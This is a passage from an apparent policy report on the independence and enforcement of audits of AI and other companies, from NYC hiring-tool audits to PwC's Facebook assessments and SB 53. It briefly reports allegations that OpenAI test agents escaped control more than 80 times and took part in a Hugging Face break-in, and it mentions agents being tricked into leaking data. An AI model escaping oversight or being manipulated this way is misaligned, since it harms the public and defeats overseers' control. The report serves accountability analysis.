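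DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells Local Law 144 audits, report that DCWP refused to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. These refusals leave the biggest gap in enforcement open, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain.

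The city has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to DCWP's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. They could recalculate an impact ratio, which the department previously had little expertise to do. On 1 October 2026, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that an organisation can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The department's most prominent success so far, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay, not hiring tools.

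Other states have put more weight on how employers use the tools. Connecticut took much of its framework from New York's, but its new law requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Colorado's law goes further. If an automated tool contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain the decision within 30 days and, on request, let the applicant correct the data and have a person reconsider. These duties would produce much of the evidence that an auditor needs from an employer. They are due to begin on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by xAI, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

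### Two audits that vendors paid for

Vendors were commissioning audits of hiring tools before New York required them. In January 2021, HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, publicised an audit by ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. ORCAA had examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career jobs, largely by asking stakeholders about their concerns. HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Readers had to accept HireVue's terms to download the report.

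HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, the practice that had drawn the most criticism. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected that the audit hadn't covered facial analysis at all, so readers of the publicity could easily think it had cleared HireVue of charges it never examined. In ORCAA's defence, an audit of one product is still worth having, and the report was open about its scope, though ORCAA had less control over the publicity.

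The other vendor, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played a set of computer games. It paid a team from Northeastern University to examine its source code and check whether the software tested its models against the four-fifths rule, as the company claimed. Payment didn't depend on the result, and the researchers were free to publish what they found. The software passed the audit, which didn't cover whether the games identified good employees or what pymetrics' clients did with the recommendations.

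Christo Wilson and three colleagues from Northeastern published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) with four co-authors from pymetrics, including its chief executive. They defended this kind of cooperation by arguing that companies will volunteer for audits only if the process is practical and constructive. They have a point, since no outsider could have read the source code without the company's consent. But sharing authorship with the audited party makes an audit look much less independent, even when the contract protects the findings. Still, the Northeastern team's question had a checkable answer, and another team with the same code could have repeated the work.

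An applicant could not learn from either audit whether a particular employer had treated her fairly. Many of the audits that employers later posted under Local Law 144 covered HireVue's tools. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that the reports on these tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses. This is legal because the law allows an audit to pool data from several employers. As a result, an airline and a clothing retailer, which presumably hire for different jobs and set different cut-offs, may be showing applicants the same numbers.

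### Certificates that buyers rely on

Few buyers of AI systems can audit a vendor themselves, so they ask for a certificate. The most familiar in business software is the SOC 2 report, for which the vendor hires and pays an accountant to examine its controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the vendor can add other areas, such as privacy or confidentiality. The accountant examines the controls either on a single date or over several months.

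A SOC 2 report might show that a vendor promptly cancels former employees' passwords. It wasn't designed to show whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gives customers correct answers or can be tricked into revealing their data. AIUC-1, a standard from AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, is meant to fill this gap. The AICPA and AIUC recently announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai describes it as combining established assurance practice with quarterly technical tests of the agent.

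Quarterly testing is a big improvement on a yearly audit for a product that may change every few weeks. If a vendor introduces a fault the day after a test, customers might rely on the certificate for three months before anyone retests the agent, compared with a year under Local Law 144. But the vendor is still the most likely buyer of the certificate, and it has the usual reasons to prefer a quick and agreeable certifier.

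A buyer can also misread an accurate certificate. Suppose an airline buys a certified agent to answer customers, connects it to its booking system and allows it to issue refunds of any size. The tests may have shown that the agent resists manipulation in the vendor's standard set-up, where it could only answer questions. They don't show whether it still resists when a successful trick is worth thousands of dollars. If the airline rewrites the agent's instructions every week, even next quarter's test of the vendor's version won't cover the version its customers use.

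SOC 2 reports partly address this problem by listing the controls that the customer has to operate for the vendor's controls to work, such as deciding which staff get access. A buyer that doesn't read this list has less protection than it thinks. AI certificates could include a similar list of permitted uses, settings and human checks, and the buyer's own auditor could then test whether the buyer had followed it.

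DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's bias audit complies with New York's law. It suggests that they consider having outside lawyers lead a "privileged" review of their audits, whose results the employer can usually keep out of court. This is sensible advice for finding and fixing problems early, but it also lets an employer learn that its posted audit is wrong without the applicants who rely on it finding out.

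## What follows when an auditor finds a breach

An auditor can conclude that a company broke its charter, but can't fine the company, halt a release or compensate the people the breach harmed. Others must take those steps, and they must first learn of the breach.

The auditor usually reports the breach to the company's managers, who should correct the problem and pass the finding to a board committee. If the breach may also have been illegal, a regulator can investigate and a court can impose a penalty. Customers and the public can react at any point if someone tells them about the breach.

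| Who receives the finding | What they can do | How it can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Fix the problem | Executives dispute the finding or don't pass it on |
| Board committee | Order a fix and check it | Directors accept the managers' explanation |
| Regulator | Demand records, investigate, sue | Nobody reports the breach, it broke no law, or officials lack staff |
| Court | Order changes and penalties | The judge rejects the case, or the two sides settle |
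| Customers | Stop buying, or claim under a contract | The company keeps the report confidential |
| Public | Put pressure on everyone else | The company redacts the evidence |

Under the White House Accord, a finding need not travel beyond the second row.

Suppose an auditor correctly finds a breach, and managers, directors, the regulator and the court each have a 70% chance of acting properly on the finding. The chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the auditor could report straight to the regulator, only the regulator and the court would have to act properly, and the chance would rise to 49%. A more independent auditor would produce more true findings but wouldn't change either percentage.

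### PwC's clean report on Facebook

In 2011 Facebook, now called Meta, settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement became a binding order in 2012, which required a privacy programme and an outside assessment of that programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which assessed the programme for years and reported no breach.

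PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the two years to 11 February 2017, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. But MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK* notes that Facebook had found out in late 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. The Guardian reported the harvesting in December 2015, so PwC could have learned of it from public reporting.

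PwC has a partial defence. The app gathered the data mostly before the two years under review, and an opinion that controls work reasonably well doesn't guarantee that nothing went wrong. But during those two years Facebook was deciding how to deal with a developer who had misused its data, and a privacy programme exists largely to handle such cases.

PwC's method helps to explain the miss. PwC (2018) listed its procedures as inquiry, observation and inspection, and based its opinion on the description of the privacy programme in "Management's Assertion". Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that this can be circular, because managers assert that they have a reasonable programme and the assessor then looks for evidence that the programme they described exists. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump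 over a bar that the jumper designed.

Google was under a similar order, and its assessor checked seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Gray objects that FTC privacy cases usually arise from something the company overlooked or didn't properly disclose, which an assessor who starts from the managers' account will rarely find. She also criticises the assessments for failing to identify what the companies had promised their users, although an FTC official had told the public that auditors would check this.

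PwC's dependence on Facebook may have made it less curious, but a firm with no stake in Facebook could have followed the same method and missed the same thing.

PwC later lost the assignment. The FTC's chairman told a senator that the agency had "effectively removed" insufficiently rigorous assessors by not approving them again, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019). His letter didn't name PwC, but earlier documents identify it as Facebook's assessor. If PwC lost only the assignment, it lost no more by being exposed than it would have by offending Facebook. In the earlier model, L then equals V, and honesty was the better choice for the auditor only if the chance of exposure was greater than the added chance of losing the client. The removal also shows that the FTC already had a say over the assessor under the first order,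 but this hadn't been enough to produce a rigorous assessment.

### The stricter order of 2019

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the first order. The new terms, in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), still let Facebook select its assessor, but reduced what it could gain from the choice:

- A board committee of independent directors must approve the assessor, and so must an FTC official. Facebook can't remove the assessor without a majority of the committee.
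- No finding may rest primarily on what managers assert. The assessor has to identify the evidence it examined and explain why it was sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor. If it confirms that an outside developer has probably misused the data of 500 or more users, it has 30 days to report this to both the assessor and the FTC.
- The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers in the room.
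- The assessor must keep its documents for five years and can't withhold any of them from the FTC as confidential.

The reporting rule would have applied to a case like Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must also certify compliance every quarter, and the FTC warned that a false certification would expose him to civil and criminal penalties.

Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Facebook's violations were a direct result of its advertising business. If he was right, a better assessor would keep finding breaches that the company had good commercial reasons to repeat.

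The next assessor was less flattering. In its first report, which covered the six months to April 2021, it found the foundations of an effective programme in place but said that "substantial additional work is required", according to Truth on the Market's *Biweekly FTC Roundup* (2023). Facebook had again selected the assessor, so a company's power to choose doesn't guarantee a favourable report. But this is an imperfect test of the new rules, because the programme was only months old and, after the scandal, an assessor had little to gain from declaring it perfect.

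Action on the finding was slow. The report was redacted when it became public, and Meta said the FTC had decided on the redactions with input from the company and the assessor, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tougher restrictions, and Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya In the Matter of Facebook, Inc*, cited the assessor's findings as one of the reasons. The restrictions included limits on using young people's data, and Truth on the Market questioned how those limits related to the violations the FTC alleged.

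Meta challenged the FTC's power to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 an appeals court let a district court consider the challenge (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). On 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026). That was more than five years after the end of the period the assessor had criticised.

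### Inspections that clothing brands paid for

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked at least two of its factories against a code of conduct that didn't cover whether the building was sound. Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

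Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year for the new inspections, depending on how much it bought from the country, but the brands didn't control the inspections. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair. The chief inspector couldn't work for a brand, union or factory at the same time. Managers and worker representatives were due to receive each inspection report within two weeks, and the public within six, whereas RINA never gave its report to the victims' families at Ali Enterprises.

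An adverse finding also required the factory to make repairs on a schedule and the brands to make sure it could afford them, for example by lending it money. If the factory still refused after warnings, the brands had to stop buying from it. Unions could bring a complaint against a brand that neglected these duties. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and the courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

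By October 2014, inspectors had examined 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, or about 72 per factory. When the agreement expired in May 2018, it covered more than 1,600 factories, which had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in their first inspections. Unions took two brands to arbitration over delays, and both settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

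The programme had serious limits. Most factories missed their original deadlines, the arbitrations took more than a year, and the names of the two brands stayed secret. In July 2017, a boiler explosion killed more than ten people at Multifabs. The programme had inspected the factory, but its inspections didn't cover boilers. Factory owners and the government resented the foreign-run inspectorate. After a long court dispute, a new council took over in 2020, with factory owners holding a third of the seats.

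These inspectors reported tens of thousands of adverse findings, even though the brands paying them could have had to pay for repairs or lose a cheap supplier as a result. This suggests that payment by the audited side does not by itself determine what auditors report. The evidence is only partial, because the brands were paying for inspections of other people's factories, whereas an AI developer hires an auditor to check itself.

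Another programme makes it harder to know why the Bangladesh Accord worked. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American brands set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which didn't give unions an equal share of control. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Some factories belonged to both programmes, and the Alliance was under pressure to match the Accord, so its record doesn't show that union control was unnecessary. But both programmes sent engineers to inspect physical hazards, published their findings and cut off factories that refused to make repairs, which may explain much of their success.

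For AI companies, the enforcement may be harder to copy than the funding. A brand could threaten to buy its shirts elsewhere, but no single customer has such power over OpenAI or Anthropic. A large business customer could still write the charter into its contract, including the right to see adverse findings and to leave without penalty if the developer doesn't fix the problem in time.

### When accountants must go over a client's head

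US law obliges the auditors of public companies to do more than write a report. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, an auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act must follow a fixed sequence:

1. Work out whether an illegal act probably occurred and how it could affect the company's accounts.
2. Tell the appropriate managers, and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
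3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, and the company's failure to deal with it would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation, report this conclusion to the full board.
4. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC, the market regulator, and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must give its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

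The company therefore can't end the matter by firing the auditor or by doing nothing. Nobody can privately sue the auditor over what it tells the SEC in such a report, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully stays silent. A nervous auditor can also tell an angry client that the rule leaves the auditor no choice.

Auditors seldom get to the last step, and the SEC received only a few dozen such reports in the rule's early years. This may be because boards usually act in time, knowing what comes next, or because auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would force them to report.

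Section 10A would rarely help with an AI charter. It applies to auditors of financial statements, and they must report to the SEC only if the illegal act materially affects the accounts. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could break its safety framework without any such effect.

An AI auditor under a confidentiality agreement has weaker options. It can tell the managers and, if the contract allows, the directors, as Transluce can at OpenAI. It can also refuse to give a conclusion, or withdraw. The public may never know that the company had an auditor unless the contract lets the auditor announce its withdrawal. If the auditor publishes the finding, the company can sue.

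Going to the authorities in private is safer. Federal law protects people from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. An SEC rule also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible violations of securities law. But both protections apply only when someone suspects a violation of law, and breaking a voluntary pledge often isn't one. Neither protection requires the company to invite the auditor back.

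A contract could fill much of this gap by copying the sequence in Section 10A. If an auditor found that a developer had released a model without a test that its framework required, the auditor would tell the board committee, which would have, say, ten business days to notify the state's attorney general. If the auditor received no proof of that notice, it could send the attorney general its own report without breaking the contract. This would prevent the company from keeping the breach from the authorities while still letting it protect its trade secrets from the public.

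### What California requires of a published framework

In California, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework may be breaking the law. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the first U.S. law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law's strictest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to cause more than 50 deaths.

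SB 53 also forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. A business that only uses someone else's model has no such duty, whatever its own charter promises.

SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. But the law doesn't require an outside audit of whether the developer follows the framework, so the attorney general may have to learn of a breach from an employee, a journalist or the company itself. The law's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees who work on serious safety risks, but not outside auditors.

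Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI had treated as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI denied it (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). The law made OpenAI's framework binding but left its wording ambiguous. The two sides disagreed about whether the framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself for any model this capable at hacking, or only for those that can also work alone for long periods.

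A lenient audit could also help a developer defend itself in court. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer accused of falsely claiming compliance could produce a favourable report from its auditor as evidence of both. Gray wanted the FTC to make clear that merely obtaining an assessment does not give a company this protection, and California could do the same.

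### Outside evaluation under the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on outside testing. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to test the models for large-scale risks themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders of their choosing do so too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one.

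The code also gives outsiders some freedom to publish. Developers must offer a number of independent evaluators free access to their models for testing after release. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data or deliberately disrupting the service. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 terms let evaluators publish only with its written approval, and the excerpts it released contained no such limit on delays.

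A developer also includes evaluators' reports in the file it sends to the EU's AI Office, so the office can read a bad result without waiting for the developer's board to act. But the code asks evaluators to test models, not to judge whether the developer has kept all its promises.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act by other means. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, a much greater threat than $1 million per violation.

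### Whether a false claim of compliance is deception

Even where no law requires a charter, a company can face legal action for what it tells customers about its charter. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. This also applies to an ordinary deployer, such as a bank that advertises a fairness charter for its chatbot.

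"We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false. "We will test every model before release" is a promise about the future, and breaking it doesn't prove that it was deceptive when made, although continuing to advertise it after the tests have stopped might be deceptive. "An independent auditor confirmed that we kept our charter" is a statement of fact, and it is misleading if the auditor carried out only a few agreed checks or found a breach that the company left out. A cautious company may therefore say less about compliance once it has an auditor who could contradict it.

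The FTC's first case against a company often brings in little money. Gray explains that companies almost never pay in an ordinary privacy case when consumers haven't lost money directly, but they can be fined for violating an earlier order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was for such a violation. An AI company that made a false claim about its charter might at first receive only an order to stop, perhaps one that also requires an assessor.

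Penalties under state law can be far larger. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders, on matters such as privacy and harmful content, were misleading. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, and the verdict came nearly 11 years after Facebook learned of the data harvesting. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, based on the size of each statement's audience, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). The judge calculated that, at up to $5,000 per violation, the law supported a penalty of more than $219 billion, then reduced it to $25 billion. Meta argued that the state hadn't proved that anyone was misled, and it plans to appeal, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*.

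### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Neither claim is made under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

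According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

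The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits it made through misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty for the two named defendants would be $400,000. If the court instead counted each member of an audience, as the New Mexico jury did, a misleading statement seen by a million people would bring a penalty of $5 billion.

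Courts can also order outside supervision. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Meta accepted similar supervision in August 2026, when it settled with 29 states over alleged harms to children. Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an auditor, which will publish summaries of its reports and review Meta's plans for correcting serious failures, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026). A company that has to accept such an auditor cannot end the audit just because it dislikes the findings.

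California Attorney General Rob Bonta had more power to obtain evidence than any auditor has. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the state is right, an auditor's working papers could be valuable evidence, and a contract that requires the auditor to return or destroy them would weaken a later case.

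Pusateri also defended OpenAI by pointing to an independent report that the company had commissioned and published, presumably the one by METR and Redwood Research. The terms of that investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the main subject of the state's complaint.

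## Who else could choose and pay the auditor

Meta gave up the sole power to choose its auditor when it settled with 29 states in August 2026. Most AI companies still choose their auditor alone, pay it, can end the arrangement, and decide who reads the full report. Most reforms take away only one or two of these powers. The table compares seven arrangements, some of them only proposals.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who receives the full report |
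|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit with safeguards | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Pooled fund (proposed) | The fund | Several companies, through the fund | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Corporate monitor after a criminal settlement | US Justice Department, from the company's candidates | Company | Justice Department | Company and Justice Department |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta, now mostly the board itself | Meta, through a trust | The trustees | The board publishes its decisions |
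| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act bill | Company, from a licensed list | Company | Company, though government can revoke the licence | Company and Commerce Department |
| Insurer's auditor (proposed) | Insurer | Insurer, out of the company's premium | Insurer | Insurer |
| Government evaluator | Government | Taxpayers | Government, though the company can refuse access | Government, and usually the company |

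### Safeguards that leave the client paying

The mildest reforms let a company go on hiring and paying its auditor but limit their other ties. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with stricter limits at each level. At the lowest level, auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they also need income from several sources, disclosed terms of engagement and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and company. The third level is the first to require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, and it also gives an oversight body the unredacted report. At the highest level, several teams with no shared dependencies work separately, and government probably takes part.

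Brundage and colleagues don't expect the third level to be feasible before early 2027, so for now a company could pay for any audit that met their standard. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this is too lax. Auditors there misreported simple measurements when the plants hired them and nobody checked, and low-level audits consist mostly of simple measurements. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but they found too little evidence on which works to recommend one.

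A cap on income from one client is hard to meet in such a small market. Accountants' rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If a specialist firm audited all six signatories of the White House Accord for equal fees, each would provide 16.7% of its income. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to meet a 15% cap and ten to meet a 10% one. By DeAngelo's argument, the break-even chance of exposure would fall from 20% with six clients to 17% with seven and 11% with ten. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors who also serve clients outside frontier AI. The second option seems better, because a threshold high enough to fit the present market would change little.

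A ban on other business does more, at least in theory. In the earlier example, dropping the client's other contracts cut the chance of exposure needed to keep the auditor honest from 54% to 9%. But the effect depends on what the ban covers. The European Union caps what an auditor can earn from other services to an audit client at 70% of its average audit fee. A cap like that could miss most of Accenture's conflict, because Accenture earns money when other businesses adopt Claude, whoever pays. American rules for financial auditors also cover joint business ventures. In 2004, an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new public companies as audit clients for six months, because it had promoted and installed PeopleSoft's software while auditing PeopleSoft.

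Banning auditors from owning shares in the audited company or having recently worked there is harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own such shares but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They would also let a recent employee work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question, but they admit that the subcontractor might then do all the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only.

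### What rotation achieves

Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client, so an auditor in its last term cannot be renewed. Italy required listed companies to change audit firms after three three-year terms, long before the rest of the EU set a limit. In the model, q should fall to about zero in the third term. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) tested this in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* and found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounts in the third term than in the first two.

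The drawbacks of rotation appear in a new auditor's first years. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that new auditors in Italy worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year, for fees 16% below normal, and more than recovered the discount later. Earnings quality was also lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. The results of both studies may partly reflect how well the auditor knows the client. An auditor knows the client best in its last term, so some of the improvement that looks like independence could come from experience.

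Gujarat's original rules are a warning against relying on rotation alone, because they required it and auditors still passed most violations.

In AI, an auditor that leaves one developer will probably want to work for another of the six, and perhaps return to the first a few years later, so it still has a reason to be known as agreeable. Rotation also conflicts with depth, because Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to change companies after a set period, while an audit at Brundage and colleagues' third level needs a lead auditor who stays for years. A single term of, for example, four years, which the company could not shorten or renew, would partly meet both needs.

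### A common fund that assigns auditors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $20 billion a year would pay $10 million.

If six companies paid $10 million each, the fund could buy 60 audits a year at $1 million each, which is Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate for an audit at their second level. Finding 60 qualified teams would be much harder than raising the money.

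Under pooled funding, a company can't punish an auditor by withholding its fee. It can threaten to leave the fund, but if six companies contributed equally, its departure would cut the budget by only a sixth, and no single auditor would bear the whole loss. The companies could still press for something they all want, such as narrow audits and reports that draw little attention. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, bring in the founding members and the first money. The people who write the fund's rules could matter more than its contributors. Compulsory contributions would at least stop companies from threatening to leave.

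Anthropic, one of the companies that would contribute, favours paying auditors from pooled or government money in the long term. The Gujarat experiment is also evidence for central payment, although this was only one part of the reforms there.

Such a system can also fail because fees are too low for the work and too few firms have qualified staff, as happened with English local councils. Since 2018, a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments has chosen the auditors for nearly all of them and set the fees, which the councils pay. These councils could not choose a lenient auditor, but many of their accounts were years late in reaching the people who relied on them. For the 2022–23 accounts, auditors finished only five of 467 audits by the September deadline. The company told councils to expect fees about 150% higher under its next contracts.

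An AI fund could face the same shortage. It would also have a problem that councils don't pose, because a company such as OpenAI would still control access to its models and records after the fund assigned it an evaluator. When companies joined, they would have to promise to admit whichever auditor the fund sent. Brundage and colleagues add a useful rule from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it.

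### Monitors whom the Justice Department approves

A company that settles a criminal case with the US Justice Department sometimes has to accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks for a few years whether it is keeping its promises to reform. The company pays the monitor. It normally proposes several candidates, and the department approves one or asks for more names. The company can't dismiss the monitor on its own, and the monitor reports to both the department and the company.

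This arrangement has produced findings unwelcome to the company paying for them. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting to failures that let drug cartels launder money. In 2015 the monitor told the Justice Department that the bank's reforms were moving too slowly. A judge ordered the release of a redacted version of the report the following year, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. Customers could not read the report, so they had to trust the government to act on it.

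A government's choice can also reflect its officials' friendships. In 2007, the federal prosecutor Chris Christie picked a firm run by John Ashcroft, his former boss as attorney general, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer for a fee of $28 million to $52 million. After criticism, the Justice Department introduced committees to vet candidates. Since 2023, it has also made companies promise not to hire their monitor for three years after the monitorship ends. Hourly pay creates another bias, because monitors earn more by finding more work.

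Companies have kept most of their influence earlier in the process, when they negotiate whether to have a monitor at all. In 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over its 737 MAX aircraft and accept an independent monitor. A judge rejected that deal, and in May 2025 the Justice Department settled for a compliance consultant whom Boeing would hire itself. The same judge reluctantly dismissed the case that November and criticised the idea that Boeing could repair its safety culture with a consultant it chose. Also in May 2025, the department adopted a policy that made monitors rarer and required caps on their fees.

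For AI companies, the larger limit is that the department needs a criminal case before it can demand anything, and breaking a voluntary charter usually isn't a crime. Somebody else also has to find the first breach before a monitor can help prevent another.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known outside body that applies a technology company's own published rules. It isn't an auditor, but since 2020 it has reviewed individual decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, under a published charter that sets out its powers. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees pay the board's members and can remove them for breaking its code of conduct, but not for their decisions. Meta picked the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members.

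Within its limits, the board has been willing to embarrass Meta. It has overturned the company's decision in most of the cases it has taken, and Meta has to carry out those rulings unless doing so would break the law. In May 2021, the board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. But it also found that indefinite suspension was not among the penalties in Facebook's published rules, and it told the company to choose one that was. An auditor of an AI charter would similarly have to judge whether a deployer's actions followed the published charter.

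The trust had secured the board members' pay, but Meta kept control of the evidence they needed. Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions in the Trump case. It also didn't mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users extra protection from ordinary enforcement, until the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the normal process.

Meta also kept control of the rules. The board can overrule the way Meta applies a rule but can only make recommendations about the rule itself. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its policy on hateful conduct. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. An AI auditor with an equally secure income also could not stop a developer from rewriting its charter. The board will eventually depend on Meta for more funding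 too, because the trust is spending its money.

### Licensed private verifiers

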